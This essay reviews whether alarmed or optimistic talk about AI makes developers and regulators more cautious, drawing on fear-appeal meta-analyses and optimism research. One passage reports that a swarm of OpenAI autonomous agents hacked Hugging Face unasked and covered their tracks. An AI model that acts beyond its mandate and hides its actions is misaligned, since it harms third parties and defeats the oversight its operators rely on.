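# Does optimism or alarm about AI change how careful developers and regulators are?

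## What is claimed about optimism, alarm and caution?

People disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), that debate had "hardened into warring camps" by September 2026, with a cautious middle between them. People also disagree about how to talk about the danger. This second disagreement gets less attention, but it depends on the testable claim that the tone of the debate changes how careful people are.

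The claim matters to anyone who has to choose a tone. Suppose the head of a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, is about to address the staff before a release. The speaker could dwell on what might go wrong, in the hope that the engineers test harder, or tell them that the problem is soluble, in the hope that they keep working on it. A campaigner writing to a legislator faces the same choice, with less control over what happens next. Both want precaution, meaning a step that requires some sacrifice but lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as a test, a delay, a safeguard or a binding rule. Even if they knew whether AI is dangerous, they would not know which tone works, because a warning can make people careful, or fail to, whether or not it is accurate.

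### Four claims and the people who make them

The most familiar claim is that alarm, meaning a message or belief that stresses how likely or how severe a danger is, produces caution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made this case at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child in a dark bedroom who switches on the light and finds that the shapes on the chair really are creatures. He wanted AI developers to tell far more people what worries them, ask how those people feel, and build policy from the answers. He argued that once the worry is public, voters can force companies to publish data on jobs, children's safety and models that misbehave, and that a crisis lets policymakers justify bigger steps than they would otherwise take. He did not recommend frightening people for its own sake, and thought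 insiders should spend less time pressing their own scenarios and more time listening. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded with a charge of self-interested "fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark also claimed in his speech that optimism makes people complacent. Some people, he said, badly want to believe that the creature is a pile of clothes, and they would like everyone to turn the light off and go back to sleep. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He complained that many US policymakers saw nothing to worry about, and described the essay as an attempt to "jolt people awake".

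Yet Amodei also argued in the same essay that alarm can backfire. He warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, meaning that alarm paralyses people. He also thought that alarm divides people. On his account, sensational voices called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, the issue became polarised, and by 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions. Amodei has no comparison to support this causal account, and near the end of the essay he gives a rival explanation, which is that there is so much money to be made from AI that even the simplest measures struggle to get through. If money was the obstacle, a calmer tone in 2023 might have changed very little.

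Another version of the backfire claim is that alarm speeds up a race in which each developer or country fears that extra caution will let a rival win. Amodei does not assert this, but his essay illustrates how it could happen. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He suggests that a competent security official might call this the most serious threat in a century. He then recommends that democracies deny advanced chips to autocracies to gain a lead of a few years, which they can use to build AI more carefully. A government could accept the threat and the need for a lead, but then fail to use that lead to be more careful.

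Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, objected to alarm for a different reason. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he described a "demoralization campaign" lasting six decades, and listed existential risk, tech ethics and risk management among its names. He attacked the Precautionary Principle, which holds that protective measures should not wait for proof of harm. He argued that it had held back civilian nuclear power, and that any slowing of AI would likewise cost lives. He believed that warnings about nuclear power had worked, and that the resulting caution had done great harm. He and Clark disagree more about whether caution is good than about whether alarm can produce it.

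The remaining claim is that optimism sustains protective effort. Amodei defended it in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, the hopeful counterpart to his later warning. He first explained why he would keep talking mostly about risks. He argued that market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks, and that a company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. He nevertheless described at length how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty, because he thought that fear was not enough of a motive and that people needed something to fight for.

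Andreessen's manifesto ends with a related idea from the physicist David Deutsch, that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and they are responsible for it. But Andreessen wanted optimism to keep people building, and it may do that without making them any more careful.

### Two kinds of optimism

Clark called himself an optimist and, a few sentences later, "deeply afraid". The two are consistent because "optimist" can refer to several beliefs. In one of his uses, a technology optimist expects very powerful AI to arrive, perhaps soon, which leaves open whether it will be safe. Two other meanings bear directly on precaution, with one favoring more of it and the other less.

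Optimism about the danger is the belief that harm is unlikely or would be mild. Confidence in the remedy is the belief that a precaution works, which psychologists call response efficacy, and that one can carry it out, which they call self-efficacy.

A householder who thinks she won't have a fire has no reason to buy a smoke alarm. She has good reason to buy one if she thinks that a fire is quite possible, that an alarm would wake the family in time, and that she can fit it and keep the battery fresh. Friends might call her an optimist in either case. If she fears a fire but believes that smoke alarms never go off when they should, she still won't buy one, however worried she is.

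So the claims that hope makes people complacent and that it keeps them trying can both be true, because they are about different kinds of hope. A survey that measures only whether people feel optimistic about AI doesn't separate the two kinds, so its results will be hard to connect with what people do.

Amodei's essay expressed strong alarm about the dangers of AI, but also confidence that the odds were good if people acted carefully. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

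In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In a commentary on it, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) took the core question to be whether the proposed measures addressed the danger, and found it unclear that they did. Because his doubt was about the remedy, more alarm would not have answered it. Amodei addressed this kind of doubt more directly in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

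### From a message to a rule

A warning about AI can lead to a safer industry through a series of steps. Someone reads the warning and feels uneasy (an emotion), comes to think that a serious accident is likely (a belief), decides to write to her representative (an intention), and writes the letter (an individual act). If enough others do the same, a legislature may pass a law and an agency may enforce it (an institutional rule). Belief can also come before emotion, and some people skip one of them.

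Each step also depends on things other than the step before it. The reader's belief depends on what else she knows, and whether she writes a letter depends on whether she has a free evening. The law depends on committee time, opponents, and wording that lawyers can agree on. The effect of an early change therefore tends to shrink at later steps.

A message's effect can shrink quickly on its way to a rule. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average) at any step produces a rise of half a standard deviation at the next, and that each step affects only the next one. There are five links from message to rule, so the effect on the rule is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.03 of a standard deviation. The figure of 0.5 is invented, and it is generous for some links. A link can also be negative. If readers resent the attempt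 to frighten them, a warning may raise worry but lower support for the law it was meant to promote.

In January 2026, Amodei noted that the public seemed very concerned about AI but that this concern had not yet turned into policy. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) observed that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change beyond recognition. Safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and collecting data about jobs, which he judged insufficient.

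The multiplication can also underestimate the effect, because it uses averages and a few people hold much of the power over AI. A chief executive who becomes frightened can order a delay the same day, whatever the typical employee feels. A crisis of the kind Clark expects could influence legislators directly, without a campaign beforehand. So a weak average effect on the public does not rule out a strong effect through one powerful person, but evidence for such an effect has to come from what developers and governments did.

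### What counts as careful behaviour

The clearest signs that a developer is careful are the tests it runs, the releases it delays and the incidents it discloses. A test is stronger evidence of care if a bad result could stop the release, and stronger still if outsiders run it. A delay counts as precaution if the company gives something up to fix a safety problem, but not if the product is simply late. Disclosure is the hardest to interpret, because a company that reports many incidents may be careless or may be unusually good at noticing and admitting them.

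The signs of a careful regulator are binding rules, staff and enforcement. Hearings, speeches and voluntary pledges may lead to these, but companies can ignore them without legal consequences. Enforcing a binding rule takes inspectors who understand the technology and somebody willing to impose a penalty.

Statements of concern come before action and should be distinguished from it, as the response to Amodei's September essay shows. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had both responded favourably, which shows at most an intention to act. Anthropic committed to some measures without waiting for its rivals. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, described this as the first such commitment by any AI laboratory but called the measures modest. Karpf asked whether the industry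 should regulate itself at all. If it should not, even a sincere change of heart among chief executives is a poor substitute for rules.

### How to weigh the evidence

Researchers who compare two groups usually report an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, if people who read a warning rate their worry at an average of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, people who read a neutral text average 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then *d* is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A *d* of 0.33 means that a randomly chosen reader of the warning will be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of the neutral text about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the warning had no effect. The figure applies only to the outcome measured, so a warning with an effect of 0.33 on worry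 might have an effect of 0.05 on behaviour, or none.

The best evidence that tone has any effect comes from randomised experiments. When chance decides who reads which message, the groups start out alike on average, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the message. Correlations are weaker evidence, because they show that worried people or companies tend to be careful, but not which came first or whether something else caused both. Case histories are the weakest, because a single episode has no comparison group and a writer can usually find an episode to suit any theory.

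Randomized experiments are the best method, but they are easiest to run on the least important part of the chain, the public's feelings. Researchers can assign a thousand people to read different paragraphs and ask how they feel a few minutes later. It is very hard to assign chief executives or parliaments to a year of alarm, so much of the evidence on releases, incidents and laws is bound to be correlation and case history.

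The main problem in interpreting that evidence is that greater danger also makes people worry more. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and according to Puel they organised themselves and covered their tracks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew "far more alarmed" as the details emerged. In January Amodei had dismissed any substantial slowing of AI as untenable, but by September he was calling for one. Puel reports that he gave as his reasons the incident and the growing use of AI to design its own successors.

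Alarm and calls for caution both rose over those months, but the hack could have caused both, so the rise doesn't show that alarmed talk changed anyone's mind. A shared cause can also make warnings look useless. If danger grows faster than precaution, the most worried years will also have the most accidents, even if the worry prevented some. Caution can also cause alarm, since a developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more faults to worry about. A fair test has to compare people who face the same danger at the same time but have heard different things about it. Randomly assigning what people hear does this. Without random assignment, the nearest substitute is to compare companies or legislatures in the same month, though the more alarmed ones may simply know more.

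## Do frightening messages lead people to take precautions?

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat and recommend an action to avoid it. Most have been about health and driving. The researchers randomly assign some people to receive a fear appeal and others to receive a milder message or none. They then ask what people think and intend, and sometimes check what they do. On average, people who receive the more frightening message take slightly more care. Researchers still dispute whether fear makes people more careful when they doubt that the recommended action would work, and they have rarely tested people who earn their living from the hazard.

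### How a warning is supposed to work

Early theorists treated fear as an unpleasant state that pushes people to do whatever relieves it. Giving up a dangerous habit brings relief, but so does ignoring the warning. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described in 1953: people stopped thinking about the topic, turned against the person who had raised it, or forgot the message and played down the threat.

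Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and revised in 1983, shifted attention from fear to the judgements behind it. In the theory, a person assesses both a threat and a remedy. For example, a driver who sees a warning about texting at the wheel judges how bad a crash would be (severity) and how likely she is to have one (susceptibility). She weighs these against what she gains from texting, such as keeping up with her friends. She then considers a remedy, such as shutting the phone in the glove compartment. She judges whether it would make her safer (response efficacy) and whether she could stick to it (self-efficacy), and weighs these against the drawback of leaving messages unanswered. The worse the threat seems relative to the gains, and the better the remedy seems relative to its drawbacks, the more firmly she intends to protect herself.

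Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, uses the same four beliefs but puts them in order and brings fear back in. The driver judges the threat first. If a crash seems unlikely or trivial, she doesn't consider the remedy, and the warning has no effect. If the threat frightens her, she considers whether the remedy works and whether she can use it. If she believes both, she controls the danger by putting the phone away. Otherwise, she controls her fear instead. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who persuades himself that he can text safely, which makes him feel better without reducing his risk of a crash.

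Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, measured three forms of fear control among people who had watched videos about unhealthy habits. Some suppressed the thought of disease. Others denied the information, agreeing that it was exaggerated. Others reinterpreted it, telling themselves that doctors would find a cure or that they knew people with bad habits who had lived long lives.

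Both theories imply that frightening people achieves little unless they have confidence in the remedy. The weak version of this prediction is that a warning has less effect, or none, on people who lack that confidence. The strong version is that the warning makes them less careful than if they had heard nothing.

### The average effect

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest pooled analysis, combining 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study compared a group that received a more frightening message with one that received a less frightening message, a neutral one or none. The studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and the researchers averaged the results when a study measured more than one. The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well)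 from 0.22 to 0.35.

An effect of *d* = 0.29 puts the average person who saw the frightening message at about the 61st percentile of those who did not. If 20 in 100 people would have taken a precaution without the message, about 30 in 100 would do so after it, by the researchers' own formula for converting between *d* and odds. Interviewed for the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small and warned against treating fear appeals as a panacea. She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", but an effect of 0.29 is too small for that.

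The messages were much better at frightening people than at persuading them. In the 71 samples where people were asked how afraid they felt, the effect on fear was *d* = 1.00, more than three times the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The gap is wider still for drivers. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing the threatening message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a *d* of about 1.7. Yet in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was *d* = 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero.

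Some kinds of message worked better than others. The table gives the averages from Tannenbaum and colleagues. An efficacy statement is a claim that the remedy works, that people can carry it out, or both.

| Kind of fear appeal | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
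| For a one-time act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| For a repeated act, such as regular exercise | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High severity and high susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| High susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| High severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |

The effect was about twice as large when the message included an efficacy statement, and also when it asked for a one-time action. Messages that stressed the severity of the harm but not the reader's own risk were the most common type and among the weaker ones. They changed attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behaviour was −0.08 to 0.42, so the true effect on behaviour could be zero. When the message stressed both severity and personal risk, the interval for behaviour was 0.24 to 0.63. This matters for warnings about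 AI because it is easier to describe a catastrophe than to show particular readers how it would affect them.

In 21 samples where researchers used at least three levels of threat, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (*d* = −0.05). The interval, −0.34 to 0.24, is wide enough to include a modest gain or loss.

These comparisons between kinds of message are weaker evidence than the overall average. Each study randomly assigned who saw a frightening message, but whether a study recommended vaccination or exercise was not randomly assigned, and the two differ in many ways besides how often one has to do them. The results also varied a great deal between samples, and about 85% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. So although the average effect was 0.29, a message may have a much larger effect on one audience and none on another.

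### Does fear work on people who doubt the remedy?

Tannenbaum and colleagues reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, and concluded that the messages work even without an efficacy statement. Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had reached a much less favourable verdict in *Threatening communication*, arguing that most of the existing studies could not test the theories.

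In their view, a proper test needs four groups. One reads a frightening message that also builds confidence in the remedy, one reads only the frightening part, one reads only the confidence-building part, and one reads neither. The researchers must also measure what people do, not what they say they will do. Only six studies met these conditions. In those studies, the threat changed behaviour only when confidence in the remedy was high (*d* = 0.31), and confidence changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). The three psychologists advised using threats only where a pilot study had shown that the accompanying material raises people's confidence.

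In 2018, Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues extended the argument to smokers. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarised their case that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. By this reasoning, frightening pictures on cigarette packets are aimed at the people they are least likely to help. Malouff agreed that experiments are good evidence but disputed what else should count.

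The two camps read overlapping research but disagreed because they counted different outcomes. Peters and his colleagues accepted only behaviour, while the larger analysis combined it with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to shift. Adding those outcomes brought in many more studies and made the average more precise, but the combined outcome is less important than behaviour alone.

They also meant different things by low efficacy. The 154 samples without an efficacy statement still showed an effect of 0.21, which refutes the claim that leaving out such a statement makes a warning backfire on average. But this doesn't show that fear works without confidence in the remedy, because people bring their own beliefs to a message. Drivers, for example, already know that seat belts work. Most readers may already have trusted the remedy, and the effect may come entirely from them. The result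 doesn't show how a warning affects someone who has thought about the remedy and decided it is useless.

However, six studies are too few to show that threat has no effect when efficacy is low. A small effect could go undetected in so little data, and no one claims that frightening messages have more than a small effect.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that warnings work better alongside a credible remedy. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) had already found that strong fear changed behaviour most when people were confident they could act effectively, and that fear appeals also prompt avoidance and resentment. It is still unclear whether a frightening message to people who lack that confidence helps slightly, does nothing or does harm.

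### Which kind of confidence matters?

Most of this research combined response efficacy and self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated them in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, including only effects on intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The average effect of a fear appeal was 0.31, close to the earlier figure.

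Messages that included a statement that the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Messages that included a statement that people can carry out the remedy did no better than those that didn't (0.29 compared with 0.31). People writing such messages should therefore focus more on explaining why a precaution works than on telling people they are capable of taking it.

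A second analysis in the same paper covered 19 comparisons in which everyone saw a frightening message and only some people also saw information about efficacy. Adding that information had an effect of 0.79, which would put the average recipient at about the 79th percentile of those who received only the threat. In this analysis and in the one by Peters and colleagues, information about the remedy had more than twice the effect of the threat. If a warning has room for one more paragraph, that paragraph should probably be about the remedy.

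The finding about self-efficacy is less certain. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux that encouraged women to exercise, varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy. According to Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures, the threat had its largest effect (1.42) on women who read nothing about efficacy, and no benefit (−0.11) for those who read only that they were capable of exercising. Neither theory predicts this pattern, but each comparison had 40 people, so chance could account for much of it.

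Telling people something does not always make them believe it. Bigsby and Albarracín coded the text of the messages, while a 2014 analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which they summarise, looked at whether confidence had risen. Programmes that raised people's sense of risk and both kinds of confidence had an effect of 0.98, compared with 0.38 for programmes that raised only the belief that the remedy works. These figures rest on seven and eight studies, but they suggest that self-efficacy matters and that a sentence of encouragement seldom produces it. Practice might work better. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín recommended training people in the skills they need instead of relying on fear alone.

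These data are evidence against the strong version of the theory, which holds that warnings without a remedy backfire. Even when messages cast doubt on the remedy, for example by noting that a person can catch HIV while using a condom, the average effect was positive (0.23, from 17 comparisons). But Bigsby and Albarracín also cite newer studies that track changes in each person's fear and find that persuasion increases with fear up to a point, then declines. Studies that compare different people cannot detect this pattern within individuals. So a warning that does no harm on average can still frighten some readers so much that it becomes less persuasive to them.

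Two later experiments show that these effects disappear easily. In one, Moussaoui and colleagues randomly assigned 230 people in Mexico and Chile to three versions of a Red Cross course on healthy living. One version described only the dangers, and the other two added practical advice before or after them. Intentions to change did not differ significantly between the versions. The study was large enough to detect a medium effect but not a small one, and because every version contained the threat, it could not show whether the threat itself helped. Within the sample, people with more confidence had stronger intentions to change, but they also showed more denial, which Witte's model does not predict.

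The other experiment, reported in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, gave some of its roughly 370 participants a more threatening article about COVID-19 than the others. The two groups' intentions to protect themselves were almost identical, at 57.99 and 58.12 points, probably because the more threatening article barely changed how threatened people felt. The difference in felt threat was statistically significant but only about a tenth of a standard deviation. People had already been hearing about the virus every day, so one more article added little.

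Researchers have since run many such experiments on vaccination. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 studies. Most dated from 2021 to 2023 and came from 13 countries, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. More than half of the studies drew on theories of framing, the choice between stressing gains and stressing losses. The outcomes included attitudes, intentions and how people search for information.

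### Fear and anger

A warning about a danger can also make people angry, and anger affects their judgement differently from fear. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner compared people who were fearful or angry by temperament, and in another study they induced the two emotions. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people made optimistic estimates and were more willing to gamble. Angry people's estimates of risk were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

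Lerner and Keltner attributed the difference to how each emotion affects people's view of a situation. Frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and outside their control, while angry people tend to feel sure of what happened and who did it, and to think somebody could put it right. Both emotions are unpleasant, so a survey that records only whether people feel negative about a technology would not distinguish fear from anger.

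A warning that names a culprit can raise support for punishment while lowering the culprit's own estimate of the risk. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chemical plant has hidden a leak. A frightened resident may think another leak is likely and move her children's bedroom to the far side of the house. An angry resident may protest at the plant, demand the manager's resignation, and take fewer precautions at home because he feels the problem is being dealt with. The manager, who thinks the report is unfair, may also be angry, and may rate the danger lower than he did before reading it.

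Fear-appeal experiments seldom separate fear from other reactions. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, 177 had no measure of fear, and the researchers note that anger or disgust may account for some of the effect. A message that irritates people may still work. Moussaoui and colleagues describe a study in four countries in which smokers who reacted more strongly against warning labels were slightly more likely to try to quit. That is a correlation, and smokers who already feel guilty may be both more annoyed and more willing to stop. Commands can also cause resentment, because they threaten people's sense of freedom. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, note that research on whether such resentment weakens persuasion has been inconsistent.

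### Warnings at work

Nearly all of this evidence concerns decisions people make about their own bodies, cars and families. Computer security is more relevant to the workplace, because organisations often try to frighten staff into using strong passwords and installing updates.

Allen Johnston and Merrill Warkentin ran an early experiment of this kind, published in 2010 as *Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors*. They warned people at a university about spyware and recommended software to remove it. The warning affected people's intentions to use the software, but the effect varied with how serious they thought the threat was, whether they believed the software worked, whether they felt able to use it, and what they thought others expected of them.

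Boss and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Systems Users Have to Fear?*, found that only one earlier security study had varied a fear appeal, hardly any had measured fear, and none had measured what users did. They then ran two studies, one on backing up data over a period of time and one on anti-malware software. A model that included fear, the rewards of carelessness and actual behaviour explained the results better than the reduced versions other researchers had used. The participants were students, though, and students backing up their own work have more to lose than employees backing up company data.

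Johnston, Warkentin and Mikko Siponen addressed that difference in *An Enhanced Fear Appeal Rhetorical Framework* (2015). They argued that ordinary security warnings have little effect on employees because the threat is to the employer's data and not to them. They added a threat of personal consequences to the usual warning and tested it on employees of a Finnish city government, who responded to hypothetical scenarios. Mentioning informal penalties, such as colleagues' disapproval, increased intentions to comply. People who protect something that belongs to someone else may be motivated more by fear of embarrassment than by fear of the hazard.

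A larger experiment, *When information security depends on font size*, gave nearly 1,500 people different computer-security warnings, or none. Fear and the intention to act differed significantly between the groups, but people's sense of their own vulnerability did not. So the warnings seem to have raised intentions without convincing people that an attack was more likely, which fits poorly with a theory that people take precautions because of their beliefs about the risk. The effects were also small, as which warning people saw accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in fear and in intention.

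### People who profit from the hazard

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to the staff of a frontier developer. Like the typical participant, many of them are young and educated, but they differ in most other respects. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. The average effect was 0.34 for students and 0.14 for the general population, although the intervals overlapped.

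A patient who ignores a health warning mainly harms himself, whereas a developer who ignores a warning about AI may harm millions of strangers. Few experiments have tested warnings about harm to other people, and their results are discouraging. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, where one person's precaution makes little difference to that person's own safety. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for such topics, 0.24, using a broader set of outcomes. They also list a 1965 experiment by Powell that compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect (0.84) and the threat to the nation had almost none (0.01). Each comparison included fewer than 30 people, so this is weak evidence.

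Developers also gain from the hazard. In Rogers's theory, a person weighs the threat against the rewards of carrying on as before. Someone deciding about a tetanus injection gains almost nothing by going without it, whereas an engineer who carries on may keep a large salary, shares in the company and a chance to work on the most exciting problem of her career. The theory therefore predicts that the same warning will influence her less.

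Pride may matter as much as money. Some experiments asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem. When such a message also mentioned death, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of −0.11, the only negative average among the kinds of message they compared. The interval was −0.41 to 0.18, which is weak evidence of a backfire and no sign of a benefit. The pattern is clearer in individual studies. One warning had an effect of 0.72 among smokers committed to quitting, while a similar warning had an effect of −0.55 among smokers committed to smoking. In experiments on drink-driving, two samples of people attached to the habit reacted against the message (−1.07 and −1.17), while a third did not (0.12). All these samples were small (25 to 60 people), and striking results can always be found among 248 samples. Still, someone who has spent ten years building AI models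 is probably more like the committed smoker than the student who has never thought about tetanus.

Expertise might also change the response. Specialists have usually heard the warning before, like the readers of the COVID-19 article, so repeating it may not frighten them. Bigsby and Albarracín describe a 2008 experiment by Nabi and colleagues in which men who considered themselves well informed were more persuaded by a message about the remedy alone than by a frightening one. Women who considered themselves well informed responded similarly to both messages. If the result for men holds for engineers, a manager who wants more testing should show them a test that catches real faults.

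It is also unclear whether a warning's effect depends on who gives it. Tannenbaum and colleagues expected warnings from a respected public body to work better than warnings from a company with something to sell, but they couldn't test this because too few studies described the source. This is a serious gap for AI because some of the loudest warnings come from companies that sell the technology, and critics accuse those companies of self-interest.

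Some differences point the other way. Professionals have skills and equipment that the public lacks, so they may feel more able to act. A chief executive's decision to postpone a release is also a one-time act, the type for which fear appeals worked best. Daily safety work, such as running every test and reading every log, is repeated, and the average effect on repeated acts was half as large. A frightening speech before a launch might therefore increase care at the launch more than in the following year's routine work.

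The greatest obstacle is likely to be doubt that precautions will work. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk whatever other smokers do. A developer who delays a model may believe that a rival will release a similar one within weeks, so that the delay would set her company back with little apparent benefit. She can be very frightened and able to wait, yet see no point in it. According to Witte's model, a stronger warning would then push her towards controlling her fear, perhaps by deciding that the danger is exaggerated or that her company will at least be more careful than the others.

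## Does optimism make people careless?

A developer who calms herself by playing down the danger may then take fewer precautions. Psychologists have looked for this effect of optimism by asking people who feel safe how they behave, and by giving people good news to see whether they make less effort. Good news does seem to make people feel safer and less motivated to act. There is much less evidence about what they then do, and in the largest experiment that measured effort, gloomy news reduced it.

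### Do people think they are safer than they are?

In Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students estimated how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Weinstein took the result as a sign of unrealistic optimism because a whole class cannot be safer than its own average, although one student may well be right, since some people do have a lower risk of a heart attack.

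Later researchers have often used the same method. They ask people to mark a scale that runs from "much less likely than average" to "much more likely", and average the marks. If the average for a bad event falls below the midpoint, they count the group as optimistic.

Harris and Hahn's 2011 critique, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, has the same main title as Weinstein's paper. It objects that people with no bias can produce this result. Suppose that 5 students in a class of 100 will get a certain disease, and that every student knows whether she is one of them. The average risk is 5%. The 95 healthy students have no risk, which is only a little below average, so each rates her risk −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The other five have a risk of 100%, far above average, but they can rate it no higher than +3. The class average is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) ÷ 100, or −0.8. The class looks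 optimistic, although nobody has made a mistake. This can happen with any rare misfortune.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ran five studies designed to avoid such artefacts and found no optimistic bias. A related finding, that people revise their expectations more after good news than after bad, has drawn a similar objection. According to Medical Xpress (2016), researchers gave the usual tests to computer simulations programmed to revise beliefs rationally, and the simulations produced the same lopsided pattern as people. Other psychologists still think the bias is real. *A Primer on Unrealistic Optimism*, a review of the literature, calls it commonplace and concludes that it affects people's mood, decisions and behaviour.

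Even if the bias is real, it is hard to tell whether it makes people careless. A woman who drives slowly, never drinks before driving and replaces her tyres on time has good reason to rate her chance of a crash below average. Her neighbour gives the same rating but drives home drunk. A survey that doesn't measure their actual risks will count them as equally optimistic. Such a survey could therefore link optimism with more care, less care or neither, even if a false sense of safety does make people careless. The same problem arises when a company considers itself safer than its rivals, because that belief may be exaggerated or accurate.

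Experiments that randomly assign reassuring information avoid this problem.

### People who like a technology think it is safer

People can be reassured about a technology without being told it is safe. In 2000, the psychologists Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson proposed that people often judge a hazard by their overall feeling about it, a shortcut they named the affect heuristic. Someone who likes nuclear power will tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it will do the opposite. In reality, a technology with large benefits may be safe or dangerous. Societies usually ban things that are dangerous and useless, so among the technologies in use, greater risk should if anything go with greater benefit.

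Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, first tested whether haste strengthens the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and surfing, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. With two extreme items left out, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, so it only modestly supports the idea that people rely more on feeling when they have little time to think.

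Their other experiment is more relevant to optimism. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Some read only that the benefits were large. They read, for example, that nuclear power does not depend on dwindling fossil fuels or imported oil and could meet growing demand for electricity, but they read nothing about its safety. Others read only that the benefits were small, only that the risks were high, or only that the risks were low.

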